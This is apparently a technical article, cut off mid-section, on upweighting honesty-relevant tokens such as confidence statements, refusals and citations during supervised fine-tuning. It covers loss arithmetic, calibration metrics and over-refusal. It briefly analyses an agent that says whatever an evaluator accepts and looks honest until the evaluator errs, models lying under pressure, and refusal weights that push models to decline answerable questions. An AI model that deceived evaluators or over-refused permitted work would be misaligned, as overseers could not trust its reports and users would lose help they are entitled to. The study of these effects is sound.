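# Upweighting honesty-relevant tokens in supervised fine-tuning and its side effects

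## Fine-tuning, token weights and what counts as honest output

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large, mixed collection. It uses a much smaller set of prompts paired with example answers that people or other models wrote. Developers use SFT to make a model answer questions and follow instructions, and to teach habits that bear on honesty, such as stating how sure an answer is, admitting ignorance, citing a source or reporting a mistake.

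Honest habits such as stating confidence take few words. Ordinary SFT counts every token of an answer equally (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), so a confidence statement that takes up four tokens of a 200-token answer supplies 2% of the terms in the loss that training minimises. Some methods give such passages extra weight, and others train only on them. It is easy to check whether the trained model then writes the phrases, but much harder to tell whether training has changed what the model is disposed to report or only its wording.

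### How SFT scores an answer

During SFT the model does not write an answer of its own. At each position it receives the prompt and the example answer up to that point, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the probability of the token that does come next and takes its negative logarithm. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. The loss, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) defines it, is the average of these costs over the answer:

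$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the answer, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower L.

A token weight is a number w_t that multiplies the cost of one token inside the sum. Ordinary SFT is the case in which *PriFT* (2026), a paper on choosing such weights, sets the weight to 1 for every target token. Take the prompt "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper?" and the example answer "The Danube is longer. Confidence: 60%". With invented probabilities, the tokens and three possible sets of weights look like this:

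| Token | Probability | Cost | Ordinary SFT | Extra weight on the confidence statement | Confidence statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Danube | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| longer | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| : | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
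| % | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The average loss over the nine tokens is 0.29 with ordinary weights and 0.67 with the extra weight. The extra weight applies to all four tokens in the confidence statement, although only "60" depends on the model's confidence. The other three are the same after every answer.

Current training services let users set token weights directly. Thinking Machines' documentation page *Cross-Entropy* describes weights that are typically 0 or 1 and a loss computed as a plain sum. Baseten's *Loss functions* documents support for larger weights and an option to divide the sum by the number of positions with nonzero weight. The choice of divisor affects how an extra weight changes the probabilities the model learns.

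### Masking the prompt is already a weighting decision

A weight of 0 is called a loss mask. The model still reads the token as context, but the token adds nothing to the loss. Masking is a form of weighting, though practitioners often treat it as a separate housekeeping step. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open datasets for instruction training, writes its loss with a factor of 1 for answer tokens and 0 for everything else. Hugging Face's widely used training library computes the loss only on the answer by default when prompt and answer come as separate fields, according to its *SFT Trainer* documentation. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202*, the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the answer is "Paris.", and only two of the six positions in the calculation count toward the loss.

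*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for masking the prompt, which is that the model should learn to respond to users rather than predict what they will ask. Loss on the prompt would waste training signal and might lead the model to memorise prompts. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) instead proposed training on the instruction as well as the answer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also had a setting for the prompt's weight, with a default of 0.01, until the company removed it in January 2024 for unknown reasons.

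In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) found that when the training answers were very short, averaging about 8% of the length of the prompts, small non-zero prompt weights improved scores on multiple-choice and some short-answer tests. The curve they fitted across all their tests peaked at a weight of about 0.24, but a weight near 1 did best on tests that called for long answers. With long training answers, they found no reliable effect of prompt weight.

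Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, generalized the idea as Weighted Instruction Tuning, which uses one weight for all prompt tokens and another for all answer tokens. Ordinary SFT is the pair (0, 1). They trained 525 models, using five base models, three datasets and six values of each weight between 0 and 1, and scored them on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and conversation. The best pair of weights for each base model and dataset beat ordinary SFT by a relative average of 6.55%. Ordinary SFT was not the best of the 35 settings for any of the fifteen combinations of base model and dataset.

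That last result is weaker than it seems. If all 35 settings were equally good and differed only by noise, ordinary SFT would still come first in none of the fifteen combinations about two times in three. The average gain is also inflated, because Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best weights on the same benchmarks they used to report the improvement. Nine of the fifteen gains were under 5%, but the other six were above 10%, which is harder to explain by this selection. And where the best prompt weight was 0, as it was for Mistral-7B on the Tülu-v2 dataset, the scheme only multiplies the ordinary loss by a constant, so that gain doesn't come from changing the balance between prompt and answer.

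The study is decent evidence that giving all answer tokens equal weight and prompt tokens zero weight is a convention, not necessarily the optimal choice. It does not bear directly on honesty, because every token within an answer had the same weight, so the experiments could not give a citation or a confidence statement more weight than the surrounding text, and none of the five benchmarks was designed to measure honest reporting.

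### What honest use of a span requires

An honesty-relevant span is a stretch of output that bears on honesty. The main kinds differ in what would make them honest:

| Span | Example | Honest use requires that |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence statement | "Confidence: 60%" | the number follows the model's own information about this question |
| Admission of ignorance | "I don't know who wrote it" | the model cannot in fact supply the answer |
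| Refusal | "I won't help with that" | any reason given is the real one, with no pretence of inability |
| Citation | "According to the 2020 census" | the model's information supports both the existence of the source and its backing for the claim |
| Report of an error | "The test I ran earlier failed" | the model's information shows that error, and the model also reports errors when silence would look better |

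The standard in every row refers to the model's own information, which separates honesty from accuracy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a statement truthful when it matches the facts and honest when it matches the speaker's beliefs. Formally, an answer is honest if it is the most probable one given the agent's beliefs. A model with wrong information about the Dnieper can therefore give an honest answer that is false.

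Measuring honesty requires a way to find out what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask a model about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, and count a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the fact. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. These correlations may not hold for newer models, but they show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. The benchmark covers only false statements, so it does not penalize a model for leaving out an awkward fact.

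Definitions differ on whether a model that is confidently wrong without knowing it is honest. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, it is. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) require an honest model to have both self-knowledge, meaning that it recognises what it can and cannot answer, and self-expression, meaning that it faithfully states what it has learned. A model that cannot recognise gaps in its knowledge lacks self-knowledge, even if its answers are sincere. Much of the training on confidence statements and admissions of ignorance aims to improve self-knowledge in this sense, and a fair part of its measured success could come from models recognising their gaps better rather than being more willing to admit them.

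Harmlessness is separate from honesty. When a model declines to explain how to make a weapon, it is deciding what to help with, and the refusal makes no claim about the world unless the model adds one. If the model has the information, answering "I don't know how" would be a harmless lie. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model Claude should behave, makes the same distinction. Claude may decline to share something and remain honest, but giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy violates honesty. The document's honesty principles concern only Claude's own assertions, while harm avoidance governs which tasks it takes on.

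Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alignment for Honesty* that people decide which requests are harmful, while which questions a model can answer depends on the model itself. The same set of refusals to harmful requests can be used to train many models, but an "I don't know" copied from one model's training set to another's may teach the second model to say it doesn't know when it could have answered.

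### Disposition and surface form

Suppose a model ends every answer with "I may be wrong". A rater looking for signs of humility will find one each time, but the disclaimer doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest by being less informative than the exchange requires. By that standard, the disclaimer probably doesn't count as honest, even though it is always true.

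The model in this example has learned a surface form, meaning the wording, position or template of a span. An honest disposition is a tendency to report what the model's own information supports, consistently across wordings, tasks and pressures. SFT can reward the surface form even if the model lacks the disposition. If every example answer ends with the disclaimer, the model can drive the loss on those tokens close to zero by learning where the sentence goes, without using anything about the question. If the disclaimer appears only on answers the model tends to get wrong, the model also has to learn something that predicts its errors. That could be its own uncertainty, but it could also be a topic, a question format or the presence of a rare name, any of which might predict errors well on the training questions and fail elsewhere.

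Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. If an evaluator makes no mistakes when scoring answers during training, an agent that reports its beliefs and an agent that says whatever the evaluator would accept can behave identically, and differ only later, on questions where the evaluator errs. The same reasoning should apply to weighted SFT, because its loss depends only on the probabilities of example tokens. A larger weight makes the examples count for more, but they remain consistent with both agents. The theorem does not rule out that some training sets make the honest outcome much more likely than others.

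### Three measures

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A lower ECE is better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

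Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 90% confidence on five answers, all correct, and 60% on the other five, one of which is correct.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers, like the blanket disclaimer, are useless for deciding which answers to trust. Model B's ECE comes from gaps of 10 points in one group and 40 in the other, but its numbers separate right answers from wrong ones almost completely. Model B is also easier to fix, since relabelling its "60%" as 20% and its "90%" as 100% would bring its ECE on these questions to zero, while no relabelling would help with Model A. Li and colleagues note another weakness of ECE, which is that the result depends on how wide the confidence groups are.

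Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, or declining a question the model could have answered correctly. A model that refuses 8 of 100 harmless requests has an over-refusal rate of 8%. For questions, Yang and colleagues compare the model's answers before and after training. Suppose it got six of ten questions right before training. After training, it answers "I don't know" to two of those six and to three of the four it used to get wrong, and still gets the fourth wrong. Its over-conservativeness score is then 2/6, or 33%, and its "prudence" score, for declining where it would otherwise err, is 3/4. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, here 0.71. A model that declined all ten questions would have perfect prudence and an honesty score of 0.5.

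## What an extra weight does to the loss and to the learned probabilities

With a weight w_t on each token of the example answer, the SFT loss becomes

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where N is a divisor that the developer chooses. To see what the weights do, it helps to look one step before the probabilities. The model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to 1. The gradient of one token's cost on the logits, meaning how fast the cost rises as each logit rises, is

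$$w\,(p - e)$$

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, and e is a list with 1 for the example token and 0 for every other token. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the example token's logit up by w × (1 − its probability) and every other token's logit down by w × that token's probability.

Consider again the answer "The Danube is longer. Confidence: 60%", and suppose that after "Confidence:" the model gives probability 0.20 to "60", 0.50 to "80" and 0.30 to "90". Ordinary SFT pushes "60" up by 0.80 and the other two down by 0.50 and 0.30. A weight of 3 triples these to 2.40, 1.50 and 0.90. The model already predicts the word "Confidence" with probability 0.90, so its push is only 0.10, or 0.30 with the weight. Most of the extra push therefore goes to tokens the model does not yet predict well. Early in training these may be the template, and later they are mostly the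 number.

### A weight cannot reverse the push

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* proves that a non-negative weight can strengthen, weaken or remove the push on the logits toward the example token, but cannot reverse it. If an example answer contains an invented citation, a low weight on the citation makes the model imitate it less. Teaching the model to avoid the citation requires a different objective, such as one that subtracts the loss on unwanted tokens.

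Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, show that a weight between 0 and 1 gives the same gradient as training at full weight toward a blend of the example token and the model's current prediction. If the model currently gives "60" a probability of 0.20, a weight of 0.3 makes the target for "60" 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.44. With a weight of 3, the same formula gives 2.6, which is not a probability, so this interpretation doesn't apply to weights above 1, which simply lengthen the step in the ordinary direction.

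The guarantee about direction covers only the direct effect of one token's loss on the logits at its own position. All positions share the same parameters, so a change made for one token also changes the predictions elsewhere. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that these indirect effects can have either sign. Upweighting a confidence statement could therefore make some tokens in the main answer more or less likely, even though their own loss weights haven't changed. The formula alone doesn't predict the direction of this effect.

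A weight of 3 also doesn't triple the change that ordinary SFT would have produced. It triples the token's first contribution to the gradient, but the token's probability then rises faster, so its later contributions shrink sooner and training follows a different path. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* contrasts this with freezing a finished update (the difference between the model before and after SFT) and multiplying it by a number. A multiplier above 1 extends the update and a negative one reverses it. In a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with learned multipliers, restricting them to between 0 and 1 cut average accuracy from 37% to 19%.

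### Share of the loss and the choice of divisor

Suppose a 300-token answer ends with a 12-token confidence statement. Under ordinary SFT, the statement accounts for 12 of 300 units of weight, or 4%. If each of its tokens has a weight of 10, it accounts for 120 of 408, or about 29%.

These shares of the weight can differ considerably from shares of the loss. In the Danube example, the confidence statement has four of the nine tokens (44%) but 67% of the total loss, because "60" was hard to predict. A weight of 3 raises its share of the loss to 86%. In a long answer with a fixed template, the statement's share of the loss may be much smaller than its share of the weight once the model has learned the template.

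The effect on the other 288 tokens depends on the divisor N:

| | Ordinary SFT | Weight 10, divided by the sum of weights (408) | Weight 10, divided by the token count (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on each ordinary token | 0.0033 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 |
| Coefficient on each confidence token | 0.0033 | 0.0245 | 0.0333 |
| Sum of all coefficients | 1 | 1 | 1.36 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights cuts each ordinary token's contribution to the gradient by 26%. Dividing by the token count leaves that contribution unchanged, but the coefficients then add up to 1.36. Under plain gradient descent on answers like this one, that is the same as dividing by the sum of the weights and raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) by 36%. This setup therefore differs from ordinary SFT in both the relative token weights and the effective learning rate, so a fair control would include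 ordinary SFT at a higher learning rate.

The choice of divisor matters less with Adam, the optimiser that most language model developers use. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has little effect. Under either divisor, confidence tokens still have 10 times the weight of ordinary tokens, so ordinary tokens contribute a smaller share of each step than they would without the extra weight.

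If a short refusal such as "I don't know" has a weight of 10 on every token, dividing its loss by the sum of its own weights cancels the 10. The refusal then counts once, not ten times as the developer expects. Dividing by the sum of weights across a batch of mixed answers avoids this.

### When a weight changes the learned probabilities

Each training example pushes the probability of its own next token toward 1. The learned probability settles below 1 because other examples continue the same prefix (the prompt plus the answer so far) with different tokens, and the pushes balance. The balance point shows a weight's long-run effect, at least for a model flexible enough to fit each prefix separately and trained on many examples of each. Real prefixes seldom repeat exactly, so "the same prefix" is best read as a group of prefixes that the model does not distinguish.

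Say that a share p of the examples at some prefix continue with a token A, and the rest continue with something else. Ordinary SFT would settle on p as the probability of A. Now give A a weight of w in the examples where it appears and leave the alternatives at 1. If the model currently gives A the probability q, the average upward push on its logit is wp(1 − q) and the average downward push is (1 − p)q. Setting them equal gives

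$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

This is the tilt formula. It multiplies the odds of A by w, which is the same as adding log w to its logit. If the alternatives also have weight w, the weight cancels and q = p. A weight shared by every possible continuation can therefore speed up learning at that position, but it does not change the best-fitting probabilities.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* that, over a full vocabulary, the best-fitting probability of each token is proportional to its share in the data times its weight. Their weights come from a frozen copy of the model, but the argument holds for any fixed nonnegative weights. When the weights come from the model being trained, the shift in learned probabilities compounds from step to step.

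The effect is largest where the examples are divided:

| Share of examples that continue with A | Learned at weight 2 | Learned at weight 5 | Learned at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 81% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### The opening token and over-refusal

If a developer gives every refusal a weight of 5 and every other answer a weight of 1, only the refusals have extra weight at the first token, where the model either starts a refusal or writes something else. The model therefore produces a refusal's opening token about 36% of the time when that token is right 10% of the time. Later in the refusal, every training example with the same wording so far is also a refusal, so all continuations have the same weight and the best-fitting wording doesn't change.

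Refusals and other answers don't always differ at the first word. "I can't help" and "I can help" differ at the second. Suppose 10% of examples begin "I can't", 30% begin "I can" and 60% begin "Sure". At weight 5 on the refusals, the probability of "I" rises from 40% to 57%, and the probability of "can't" after "I" rises from 25% to 62.5%, so the probability of a refusal is again 36%. Leaving only the word "I" at its ordinary weight would reduce the shift toward refusal but not remove it. To remove it, a developer would need to weight both kinds of answer equally through the first word where they differ, and could put the extra weight on the tokens after that.

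How much over-refusal results depends on how well the model separates the cases. Take 100 questions, and suppose the model recognises 50 as answerable and 30 as beyond it. The tilt does nothing to these 80, since their probabilities are already 0 or 1. The model cannot separate the other 20, of which it could answer 14. The examples decline 30% of questions like these, and a weight of 5 raises that to 68%:

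| Outcome among the 20 unclear questions | Ordinary SFT | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a question it could answer, when sampling | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| Declines a question it could not answer, when sampling | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Declines a question it could answer, always taking the likeliest token | 0 | 14 |
| Declines a question it could not answer, always taking the likeliest token | 0 | 6 |

The extra refusals split 70 to 30, the same ratio as in the group. The weight makes the model decline more often without improving how well it separates questions it should decline from those it should answer. Because the tilt preserves the order of the probabilities, the AUROC of the opening token's probability as a signal of ignorance doesn't change. An optional hedge such as "I'm not sure" would similarly spread to answers where the examples rarely used it, and so become less useful as a warning. Measurements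 are needed to test whether real over-refusal follows this arithmetic.

Upweighting a confidence statement that closes every answer can shorten the answers, even though no example leaves the statement out. At the end of each sentence, the model either writes another sentence or starts the statement. If the examples start it after 20% of sentences and the model cannot predict which, answers average five sentences. A weight of 3 on the statement's opening token raises the 20% to 43% and cuts the average to about 2.3 sentences. In practice, a model can often predict when an answer is complete, so the real effect is probably much smaller, but answer length is still worth checking.

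Training on the span alone is the extreme case of upweighting. Suppose some examples start the span and others don't, and the model can't tell them apart beforehand. If the loss includes the span's opening token but masks the alternatives to it, the loss is lowest when the model always starts the span, however rarely the examples did. Masking the opening token as well, or having the prompt ask for the span, avoids this.

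### What happens to stated confidence

Suppose that, after prefixes the model cannot tell apart, seven in ten training examples state 90% confidence and the other three state 30%. If the whole confidence statement has a weight of 3, the model still learns to state 90% with probability 0.7 and 30% with probability 0.3. Adding the same extra weight to all the numbers therefore doesn't make the model more cautious or bolder in the long run. It may help the model learn the numbers faster in a short training run, but if they are badly calibrated, the model will learn the bad calibration faster too.

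The result changes if the weight depends on the stated number. A developer worried about overconfidence might put the weight of 3 only on statements of 30%. The model would then state 30% in 56% of these cases, and its stated confidence would no longer match the examples. A mismatch also arises if the weight depends on whether the answer turned out to be right, because right and wrong answers then count by different amounts.

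This problem has long been known in forecasting, where a scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probabilities she believes. The logarithmic loss used in SFT is proper. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) explains that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best report is then the true distribution times the weight, rescaled, which is the tilt formula.

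They also simulate an extreme version, in which only the largest 5% of outcomes count. A deliberately bad forecast, made by adding 2.5 to the best available one, has an average error of 2.51 over all outcomes, against 0.64 for the best forecast. On the largest 5% alone, the bad forecast has the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. Scoring a model's confidence only on its mistakes would similarly favour a model that always states low confidence.

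A scoring rule can emphasize particular outcomes without distorting the forecast. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes weighted scores that remain proper, meaning that the true distribution still gets the best average score, but constructing them takes more care than multiplying the loss by a weight. When a model states its confidence as a number, developers can also score that number directly, as a tokenized Brier score does.

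### The same arithmetic in cost-sensitive learning

The tilt formula predates language models. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, studied classifiers whose two kinds of error have different costs, such as approving a fraudulent payment and refusing a legitimate one. He proved how much to reweight one class to move the classifier's decision threshold to a given probability. For an opening token with weight w, his formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + w). A model that always picks the most likely token therefore starts the span when the opening token's probability before weighting is above 50% at the ordinary weight of 1, above 17% at weight 5 and above 9% at weight 10.

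A weight of 5 on "I don't know" is therefore right for a developer who thinks a missed admission of ignorance is five times as bad as an unnecessary one. That view is defensible in medicine, for example, and a developer who holds it has chosen to accept the resulting over-refusal. The weight is harder to defend if the developer picked 5 because the span was short.

Elkan nevertheless advised against reweighting for the methods he examined. In Bayesian classifiers, it changes only the estimated base rate of each class. In decision trees, one rule for choosing branches produces the same tree whatever the class balance, and he expected the effect to be small under other common rules. He recommended training on the original data and accounting for how serious each kind of error is afterwards, when turning probabilities into decisions.

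### Why weights can fade in large networks

The tilt formula assumes that the model cannot tell apart the examples that disagree. A large network trained for long enough can memorise them individually. It then assigns a probability near 1 to each example's own continuation, and the extra weight barely changes these probabilities.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how loss weights affect image and text classifiers. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and loss weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the loss weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the networks made similar predictions regardless of the loss weights used.

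Byrd and Lipton's experiment with wrong labels is the clearest test of the formula. They flipped 5% of the labels in each class, so some dog photographs were labelled as cats. If the network could not tell the mislabelled dogs from the others, any weight above 19 on the cat label should have made "cat" the more likely label for every dog. Yet the weights had little effect on the final predictions, because the network had memorized the wrong labels individually.

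The explanation comes from theory on simpler, linear networks. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its logits larger. The examples nearest the boundary between the classes then come to dominate the loss, and the boundary settles as far from them as it can, regardless of their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formalized this explanation of why the weights' effect fades. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and doesn't limit parameter size, did not.

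For SFT, the length of training matters most. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. SFT runs are also short. Hu and colleagues used a single pass, and so did *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. A weight on an opening token would probably still have a strong effect after so little training. The effect might fade if a developer repeats a few hundred honesty examples many times, and comparing models at several points in training would show whether it does.

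Weighting the loss and changing the data also have different effects in large networks, although Elkan's formula treats them as interchangeable. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the network's predictions shifted toward the other class, and reweighting the loss did not shift them back. By analogy, adding new and varied examples of honest refusals may have a more lasting effect than upweighting existing ones.

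### Shifting the logits instead

In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that would still work when weighting loses its effect. They studied image datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others, and measured the balanced error, the error rate averaged over classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. They note that class weights give the right answer in theory but do little once a network can fit all its training data, because a solution with zero loss is optimal under any weights.

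Their alternative is to shift each class's logit according to how common the class is. One version trains the network normally and applies the shift afterwards. The other puts the shift inside the loss, so that training has to leave a larger gap between rare and common classes. The balanced errors, in percent, were:

| Dataset, with some classes made or naturally rare | Ordinary training | Shift after training | Shift inside the loss |
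|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet | 53.1 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| iNaturalist | 38.7 | 34.0 | 33.6 |

On three of the four datasets, the shift after training gave more than 80% of the improvement that the shift inside the loss gave. These networks had already learned most of what is needed to recognise the rare classes, and mainly needed a different threshold.

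The same operation works for an honesty-relevant span. Adding log w (about 1.6 at weight 5) to the opening token's logit during generation, at the positions where the span could begin, produces exactly the probabilities in the tilt formula. This needs no retraining, and the developer can adjust or undo it later. It is also a demanding baseline for weighted SFT. If a model trained with extra weight on "I don't know" only matches an ordinary model with a shifted logit, the weight has moved the threshold for declining. If the weighted model declines more of the questions it would get wrong at the same rate of over-refusal, training has improved its ability to distinguish them from questions it would get right.

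## Rules for deciding which tokens get more weight

A developer needs a rule for finding honest passages before giving them extra weight. Developers can mark the passages directly, weight only the part of the answer that decides whether it is correct, or compute a weight for every token from the model's own predictions. Much recent research takes the last approach, usually to improve scores in mathematics and code. Several of these rules would give almost no weight to an honest phrase that the model rarely uses.

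### Marking spans by hand or by pattern

One rule uses labels that mark where each honesty-relevant span begins and ends. Annotators can supply the labels, a search pattern can find phrases such as "I don't know" and "Confidence:", and an entity recogniser can mark names and dates. Every token inside a marked span gets a weight λ that the developer chooses, and every other token gets 1.

A pattern selects tokens by their wording, whether or not they bear on honesty. It would miss "I couldn't find any record of that" and match "I don't know" in a line of quoted dialogue. Upweighting its matches can also narrow the model's phrasing. If the examples split evenly between a phrase that matches the pattern and a paraphrase that doesn't, the tilt formula implies that a weight of 5 makes the model choose the matching phrase 83% of the time.

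*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for confidence and one for lack of it. It trains the model to produce the first when its answer is correct and the second when its answer is wrong. The spans to upweight are trivial to locate, and because each is a single token, there is no template to upweight. The labels depend on which answers the model gets right.

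### Marking the final answer

A worked solution may contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning and only a few that state the result. In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) propose SFTKey, which adds a training stage for the result alone. Tags in each training example separate the reasoning from the final answer. The model first goes through ordinary SFT on both parts, then through a second stage in which reasoning tokens have weight 0 and answer tokens have weight 1.

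They compared SFTKey with ordinary SFT on the same tagged data and with training on the answer alone from the start. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets of mathematics and general questions, followed by the share of outputs in the correct format, both in percent:

| Model | Ordinary SFT | Answer alone | SFTKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73 / 97 | 71 / 75 | 78 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 / 96 | 72 / 0 | 74 / 96 |
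| SmolLM3-3B-Base | 56 / 96 | 63 / 7 | 61 / 91 |

SFTKey's accuracy gains are probably less general than they look. For Qwen3-8B-Base, essentially all of the gain came from one mathematics dataset, where accuracy rose from 61% to 81%. SFTKey also trained for longer than ordinary SFT, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement.

Qwen2.5-7B never produced the required format after training on the answer alone, even though the prompt described it. A model trained only on the number in "Confidence: 60%" might similarly fail to write the line reliably. A final-answer rule could also exclude honesty-relevant tokens entirely, since a confidence statement outside the answer tags would get weight 0 in the second stage.

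### Weights from the model's own probabilities

The remaining rules need no labels and instead use the model's token probabilities at each position in the example answer. Here q is the current probability of the example token, and q₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the model from before SFT.

| Rule | Weight on the example token | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| DFT | q | neglects what the model does not already expect |
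| ProFit | 1 if q is above a threshold, otherwise 0 | drops rare names along with filler |
| EAFT | entropy of the 20 likeliest tokens, divided by log 20 | preserves confident errors |
| PriFT-prob | q₀ | neglects knowledge the original model lacked |
| PriFT-mass | 1 if tokens no likelier than the example token hold at least half the frozen model's probability, otherwise 0 | never trains on tokens the original model ranked low |
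| InfoSFT | q × (log-odds of 0.93 − log-odds of q), or 0 if that is negative | learns very unlikely openings slowly |

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They rewrite the SFT gradient as if the model were sampling its own answers and receiving a reward whenever it matched the example. The implied reward is 1/q, where q is the model's probability for the token, so it is 50 for a token with probability 0.02 and 2 for one with probability 0.5. They argue that the very large rewards make the model overfit to rare tokens. DFT multiplies the loss by q, which cancels the 1/q factor. Like the other rules here, it treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient.

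Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, replace DFT's sliding scale with a cut-off. The training program masks every token below it.

EAFT (Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning) weights tokens by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, point out that q can be low either because the model is undecided or because it is nearly certain of a different token. They call the second case a "confident conflict" and blame it for much of the damage that SFT does to existing abilities. EAFT gives these tokens a weight near 0 and keeps the weight high where the model is undecided.

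*PriFT* takes its weights from the frozen model because weights taken from the model being trained create a feedback loop. The paper sorted tokens into five groups by initial probability and tracked them through DFT training. Probabilities rose towards one in the top groups and fell towards zero in the lowest.

*InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) derives its rule from the single update that would bring the model closest to the expert who wrote the examples. This update raises the model's probability for the example token to the expert's, which requires a push proportional to the difference between the expert's and the model's log-odds (log(q/(1 − q)) for a probability q). The expert's probabilities are unknown, so InfoSFT uses 0.93 for every token, which is close to the tested models' average confidence in their own correct answers. The weight is largest when the model gives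 the token a probability of about 0.57 and reaches zero at 0.93.

### Accuracy and forgetting

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each test question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 21% before training, 24% after ordinary SFT and 37% after DFT. DFT also beat ordinary SFT on the other four models.

Part of this advantage comes from sampling, because DFT concentrates probability on fewer tokens and sampling is then less likely to pick a bad one. When Sabbaghi and colleagues always took the most likely token instead, ordinary SFT beat DFT on the MATH500 benchmark for two of three models, scoring 61.6% against 59.2% on Qwen-Math-1.5B and 24.0% against 15.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. DFT still led on Qwen-Math-7B, with 65.4% against 53.4%. InfoSFT beat both methods on all three models.

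The concentration also reduces variety. *PriFT* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 56% after ordinary SFT and 54% after DFT. When the same kind of weight was taken from the frozen model, it solved 69%.

Diao and colleagues tested forgetting directly. They trained on 19,000 mathematics problems, then measured average scores on three mathematics benchmarks and three general ones:

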